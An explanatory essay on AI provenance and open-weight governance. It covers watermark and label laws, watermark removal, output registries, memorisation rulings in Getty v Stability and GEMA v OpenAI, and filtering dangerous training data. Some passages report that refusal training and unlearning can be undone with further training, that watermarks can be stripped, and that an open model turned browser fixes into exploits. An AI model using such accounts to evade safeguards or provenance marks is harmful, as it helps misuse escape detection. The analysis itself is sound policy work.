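| In force | August 2026, December for older systems | September 2025 | August 2026 |
| Covers text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hidden mark | Metadata and watermark, under the Code | Metadata | A disclosure of the provider, system and time |
| Visible label | Users of AI must label deepfakes and some published text | Provider adds it, with exceptions | Provider must offer it |
| Social platforms | Code encourages them to keep metadata | Must check and label uploads | Must detect and show marks from January 2027 |

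The last row may matter most, since a mark that a platform removes or hides doesn't help the people who see the post. From 2027, large platforms in California must look for provenance data that follows a widely used standard, let users see it and not knowingly remove it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer an option to mark genuine photographs. Marking genuine photographs could eventually be more useful than marking AI images, because a news photographer, unlike a forger, wants people to verify the picture.

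### What happens to marks online

Tests in 2025 suggest that platforms lose or ignore many marks. That October, The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight social platforms. The file carried C2PA metadata, but only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look.

One video is a very small sample, but a larger test had a similar result. The publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated items on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them. Neither test shows how well the marks survive, since a platform can read a mark and still not display a label. Both tests took place before the European and Californian rules applied, so labelling may have improved since.

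Watermarks generally survive ordinary handling better than metadata does, but they don't survive every kind. Yizhu Wen and colleagues tested nine audio watermarking schemes in 2025 and found that none withstood every distortion they tried. An earlier study by Kirchenbauer's team found that after people heavily reworded watermarked text, a detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find the watermark at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Most social media posts are too short for that, though an essay is long enough.

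People can remove marks from AI content or forge them on real content. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a photo is genuine, and a politician could point to a forged mark to dismiss a real recording as fake. A valid C2PA signature is better evidence than a watermark in such a dispute, because a forger would need a trusted signing key.

### Registries of past outputs

A registry can identify an item that has lost its marks. An image provider would compute and store a perceptual hash of every picture it generates, as analysts do for known abuse images, and compare pictures found later with the stored hashes. A billion hashes of 32 bytes each take up only 32 gigabytes.

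For text, the provider could save each answer, or hash every run of eight consecutive words. An answer of 150 words has 143 such runs. If someone changes one word in the middle, eight runs no longer match, but the other 135 do. A registry can therefore recognise text that is too short for a reliable watermark. It can also identify the particular answer and when the model produced it, whereas a watermark may show only which company's model produced it.

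Finding more heavily reworded text requires searching by meaning. Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues tested such a search in 2023 on a database of 15 million generated texts. It found between 80% and 97% of the reworded texts, but it also wrongly matched 1% of human-written texts. That error rate might be acceptable for a journalist looking for leads, but it is far too high for a university that would use the search to punish students.

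The first draft of the Code, from December 2025, called for fingerprinting or logging "where necessary", according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that the final version makes both optional. Bontcheva and colleagues cite trade-offs with privacy and security as well as cost, and they don't consider a registry sufficient by itself.

The main privacy problem is that a provider has to keep a trace of every private answer to recognise the few that people publish. Hashing the answers gives only limited protection. A hash tree can protect short records by adding a random number to each, but a registry works only if the same text always produces the same hash. Someone who stole the hashes could therefore test guesses, for example by hashing a standard resignation letter with each employee's name in turn.

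If the registry also recorded which account received each answer, a government could use it to find out who had written an anonymous leaflet. Claude's watermark doesn't create this risk because, as Uuk notes, it carries no identifying information and can't be traced to a person or a chat. For the same reason, police couldn't use it to find out which customer generated a fake ransom note.

The Code limits a registry to outputs, so it can't become a general store of prompts. Users must also be able to control what the provider records and how long it keeps the data. This protects people who ask sensitive questions, but a fraudster could presumably switch off the recording too, and the registry would then mostly contain output from people who don't mind being traced.

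For private chats, the benefit seems too small to justify keeping a trace of everyone's answers, so the final Code was right to drop the requirement. A registry is much easier to defend when it covers only pictures that the service itself publishes. The altered photos Grok posted on X were already public, so a list of their hashes would have revealed nothing new about the users, and it could have helped other platforms recognise copies that had lost their metadata.

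### Answers that never leave the chat

A mark shows where content came from, but not whether it is harmful. An accurate summary of a medical study and an invented one carry the same watermark if the same model wrote them. A person or a classifier still has to judge the content.

Companies fail to label most of the AI-generated files they report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). A reliable mark could help investigators spend less time searching for a child who doesn't exist. But even a marked picture may be an altered photo of a real child, and a model that someone runs on their own computer may not add a mark. The victim of a fake nude can also use a mark to find out which company's model made it, so she knows where to complain.

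Tracing marked content requires someone to find it. A watermark in a private answer has no effect until the text leaves the conversation and somebody runs a detector on it. If a user reads instructions for breaking into a network and follows them, the victim sees the damage but never the marked text.

Many dangerous answers are also short. The advice that put the man with the painkillers in hospital might have been two sentences, well below the 200 tokens at which the Code requires a watermark. Even a perfect watermark would not have helped him, because he already knew the advice came from a chatbot.

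## Models run on the user's own machine

When someone runs an open-weight model privately, no provider sees the prompt, filters the answer, stores a log or adds a watermark. The free software for running the model may include a filter or a watermark, but the user can switch either off. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, users could remove the watermark by deleting one line of code. If the developer later discovers a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected model but can't recall the copies people already have.

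The largest open-weight models are too big to run on a laptop. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which would take up 550 gigabytes even at half a byte each. Most people who want such a model either use a company that hosts it, which can filter and log like any other provider, or rent servers. A firm that rents out servers knows who is paying but doesn't ordinarily read what the customer's programs produce. Image generators are much smaller, and many run on a gaming PC.

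### Three months behind, or six

The best open-weight models aren't far behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding the first public closed model to match the leading open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

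Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January at four months on its own general index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be the better guide. All these comparisons leave out companies' unreleased models.

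A filter on a hosted model therefore probably keeps an ability away from determined users for months rather than years. That delay is valuable if defenders can use it to repair software, but much less valuable if the problem would take a decade to fix.

### Looking for a text inside the weights

If nobody can inspect the answers, an inspector could try the model, which is a file with fixed contents. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues did this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

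P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

For about 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a better than 50% chance of reproducing a 50-token passage exactly. To do that, the model must give the correct next tokens an average probability of about 98.6%, since 0.986^50 ≈ 0.5. A model that gave each correct token a 50% chance would reproduce the passage about once in 10^15 attempts, so luck can't explain the result. Most of the books tested showed far less copying.

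The calculation doesn't depend on what the model happens to write that day, so nobody has to wait for the model to produce the passage. But the inspector must already have the passage, so the method can show whether a model has memorised a particular song but can't list every harmful thing the model might write, because nobody can list all its possible answers.

### Getty in London, GEMA in Munich

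Two courts considered within a week whether a model contains the works it learned from, and reached opposite results.

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in London. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its claim about training, which had taken place outside Britain, and its claim about particular outputs, because Stability had blocked the prompts. Its remaining claim was that the model itself was an "infringing copy", which Stability had unlawfully imported. Getty argued that the model counted as one because making it had involved copying Getty's photographs. It didn't argue that the weights stored them.

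Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's claim on 4 November 2025. According to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*, she accepted that an "article" in copyright law can be intangible. The claim failed because an infringing copy has to contain a copy. The weights had changed during exposure to the photographs, but she found, in a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025), that they were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

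The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over two models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GEMA's lawyers turned off web search and typed questions such as "What are the lyrics of [title]?", and the models produced recognisable versions of the lyrics. GEMA argued that a trained model is a static mathematical function, and that the randomness in a chatbot's answers comes from software that OpenAI adds afterwards and could switch off.

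OpenAI replied that its models hold only relationships between words, and that the lawyers had provoked the outputs. To show how a user can do that, it submitted a riddle of 13 questions whose one-word answers, strung together, gave lines from two of the songs. In its judgment of 11 November, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the regional court LG München I contrasted this elaborate steering with GEMA's plain questions and took the difference as support for GEMA.

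The court held that the lyrics were in the model. German law treats any physical fixation of a work as a reproduction if people can perceive the work from it, even indirectly with the help of a machine. An MP3 file is a copy even though it discards much of the recording, and so is an image file that scatters the picture's data. The judges therefore didn't require GEMA to identify the weights that held a song or explain how memorisation works. European law lets companies copy works to prepare them for automated analysis, but the court held that this exception doesn't cover copies that remain in the finished model.

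### Why the rulings conflict less than they seem to

The parties in London agreed that Stable Diffusion's weights store no visual information from the training images, as Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains. Smith therefore did not have to decide what follows if a model can reproduce a particular photograph. Whether a model's weights store training data was the main dispute in Munich.

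The agreed fact is roughly right for most pictures. Stable Diffusion's early versions took up about 4 gigabytes and were trained on around 2 billion images, which leaves about 2 bytes per image, and even a thumbnail needs thousands. But a model doesn't divide its capacity equally among images. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tried to recover the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in the training data, and got about 100 near-copies. A claimant who owned one of the copied pictures would have had a much better case than Getty. Popular song lyrics are also unusually easy to memorise, because many websites repeat them word for word.

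In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Jakub Wyczik argues that the Munich court stretched "reproduction" far beyond its intended scope and undermined the European exception for data analysis. The second complaint has some force, since a developer can't know in advance which works a model will memorise. The first is weaker, because if a short question reliably produces a song's lyrics, it is hard to see why the songwriter should care whether the file stores them as text or as probabilities.

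Neither case is finished. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she called the point novel, with "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026. OpenAI has appealed to Munich's higher regional court, and that appeal was still open in August, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). The lower court repeated its view on 31 July, when it ordered the music generator Suno to stop storing protected works as parameters and to stop offering that model in Germany, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*.

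The EU's Court of Justice may influence the German appeals through a case about Google's Gemini. In a non-binding opinion in November, an adviser to the court suggested that Google could be liable for answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

### From copyright to possession

If a model contains a work, everyone who downloads the model has a copy of the work, and every website that offers the model is distributing copies. This matters little for GPT-4o, which stays on OpenAI's servers, but an ordinary programmer who downloads an open-weight model could be infringing copyright.

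It would also give courts an object to act on when there is no provider. The Munich court held OpenAI liable for the chatbot's answers because OpenAI controlled the system and the questions were simple. A person who runs a model at home controls it, so the developer could reasonably deny responsibility for its answers. A ruling about the weights would still apply to the developer and the download site, though it might not achieve much. By December 2025, Stability had retired every version of the model in Getty's case, but retiring a model doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

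The same question could arise in criminal law, where the stakes are higher. British law on indecent photographs of children covers stored data "capable of conversion into a photograph". In 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand known child abuse images in LAION-5B, a collection of links to pictures that developers used to train Stable Diffusion. If a model had memorised one of them, its weights might contain an illegal picture under the Munich court's reasoning, and people could possess it without knowing. Smith's reasoning wouldn't necessarily protect them, because it relied on an agreement that the weights stored no pictures. However, a criminal court needn't follow a copyright ruling, and defendants who didn't know about the picture would probably have a defence.

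Even the Munich approach covers only works the model can reproduce. A new abuse image isn't in the weights in that sense before someone generates it. A legislature that wants to ban the generator therefore has to define it by its purpose.

### Offences for tools, and permission to test them

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates an offence covering generators made or adapted to create child abuse images. The government proposed a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The Act became law in April, but the provisions of large criminal-justice Acts often start on different dates, and the offence can apply only to what people do after it takes effect.

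Many such generators are small add-ons to a general model, made with a technique called *low-rank adaptation*. Instead of changing a full grid of weights, the user trains two thin grids and adds their product to the original. For a grid of 4,096 × 4,096, or 16.8 million numbers, thin grids of width 8 need only

2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers

or 0.4% as many. The result is a small file that people can easily share. It is also good evidence, because someone must have trained it for something. A general model on the same computer proves very little about its owner.

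The law made it difficult to test whether a model will produce abuse images, because the tester has to try to generate them and commits a crime by succeeding. In November 2025, the government announced an amendment to let ministers authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to run these tests. This permission is most useful for open-weight models, because a fault found after release will remain in the copies people have already downloaded.

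### Removing models from websites

A download site is a host in the traditional sense. It has a list of files, knows who uploaded them and can delete them.

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins and colleagues at Oxford counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making fake pictures of particular people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the models targeted women. Twenty photographs of the victim could be enough to make a model.

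Civitai, one of the main sites for image models, banned models that generate images of real people in May 2025 after pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face, a much larger site, where users had uploaded copies. Sites could share hashes of banned models, as they do for abuse images, but changing a single weight gives the file a new cryptographic hash and leaves the model working as before. To detect altered copies, sites would need something like a perceptual hash for weights.

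Removal still makes these models harder to find, and casual users may give up. It does not affect copies people have already saved.

### Leaving an ability out

A developer has the most control before release. It can train the model to refuse, as providers of hosted models do, but researchers have repeatedly found that anyone with the weights can undo this with modest further training. Removing knowledge from a trained model isn't much more durable. When Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained "unlearned" models on some of the removed facts in 2024, the models recovered 88% of their earlier accuracy on *other* removed facts, because the knowledge was still in the weights.

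Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training seems to work better than earlier safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, far more than the earlier safeguards had. But they could still use dangerous information if a user put it in the prompt, so a model that can search the web may find what its developer left out.

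Moonshot tried something similar with cyberattack material for Kimi K3.1 Pro. "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills" (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal reduced the improvement by only about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48. Moonshot deserves some credit for accepting a worse score, but the new model is still much better at hacking than the one before.

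This result probably differs from the biology result because growing a dangerous virus takes specialised facts that a filter can recognise, while finding a flaw in a program mostly takes an understanding of programs. No developer will remove that understanding from a model it hopes to sell to programmers.

A developer can also find out how dangerous its model could become. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company trained one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It remained weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and in biology it was only slightly ahead of open-weight models already available. This is a much better test for open weights than checking whether the original model refuses. But the result is valid only for the training methods available at the time, and people will still have the weights when someone invents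 better methods.

### After somebody has used the model

Once a generated picture is saved to a disk, the law can treat it as a fixed object. In England, it is a crime to make or possess an indecent image of a child, even if a computer produced it, provided it looks like a photograph. A separate offence covers some drawings and cartoons. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, a person without a reasonable excuse can also be prosecuted for possessing a document likely to be useful to a terrorist, regardless of who or what wrote it.

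American law gives more protection to private possession. In *United States v. Anderegg*, prosecutors accused a Wisconsin man of using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of obscene images of children. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed the charge of possessing them at home because the Supreme Court had protected private possession of obscene material in 1969. The charges of producing the images and sending some to a teenager remained, and the government appealed the dismissal.

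Investigators learned of Anderegg because Instagram reported his account. Hugh Nelson, a British man sentenced in 2024 to 18 years in prison for making abuse images from photographs of real children, had offered his services to an undercover officer in a chatroom. Laws against making and possessing such images increase the punishment for people whom the police find for another reason, and may deter others, but they don't help the police discover someone who generates images alone and tells nobody.

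Whichever model the user ran, platforms can still check a picture that the user shares, and suppliers can still refuse an order for synthetic DNA. But someone can follow instructions for a cyberattack without going through a platform or a supplier, so the remaining defence is to patch the victim's software before the attack.

### Whether to release the weights

The case for restricting release rests partly on that last example. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. A provider that noticed such work could close the account, as Google did with PROMPTFLUX, but the publisher of GLM 5.3 can't do that to someone running the model on their own servers.

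Supporters of open weights can point to real benefits. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on phones with no signal. A hospital can keep patients' questions on its own machines. When Anthropic disabled Fable for every customer in June, people running their own models were unaffected. Competition from open weights also holds down prices.

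Letting researchers run models themselves helps oversight. Cooper's team could measure memorisation in Llama without asking Meta, and O'Brien's team could let others attack its own safeguards. By contrast, SecureBio needed OpenAI's cooperation to find the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra. If all models were hosted, outsiders would depend more on the companies they are supposed to check.

The disagreement is partly about what to compare. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics should measure *marginal risk*, the harm an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They found too little evidence to measure it for most kinds of misuse. Marginal risk is the right measure for a single release but can mislead over a series, because each new model may add little risk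 beyond the last, as gpt-oss did in biology, while the total risk keeps growing.

A ban by one country would also have limited effect. Kimi, the leading open-weight model, is Chinese, and China's draft export controls exempt open-source releases. An American ban would stop Amazon from publishing the next Ergo, but it would not remove Kimi from anyone's computer. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban this year and decided against it.

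Delaying the release of a model's weights seems more promising than prohibiting it, because a developer can still publish the weights later but can't take them back once it has. The developer could first offer the model through an API, see how people misuse it, and give software companies time to repair the flaws the model can find. Moonshot took a small step in this direction, perhaps for other reasons, when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights 12 days later. Twelve days is enough to fix an urgent bug, but hardly enough to learn how people misuse a model.
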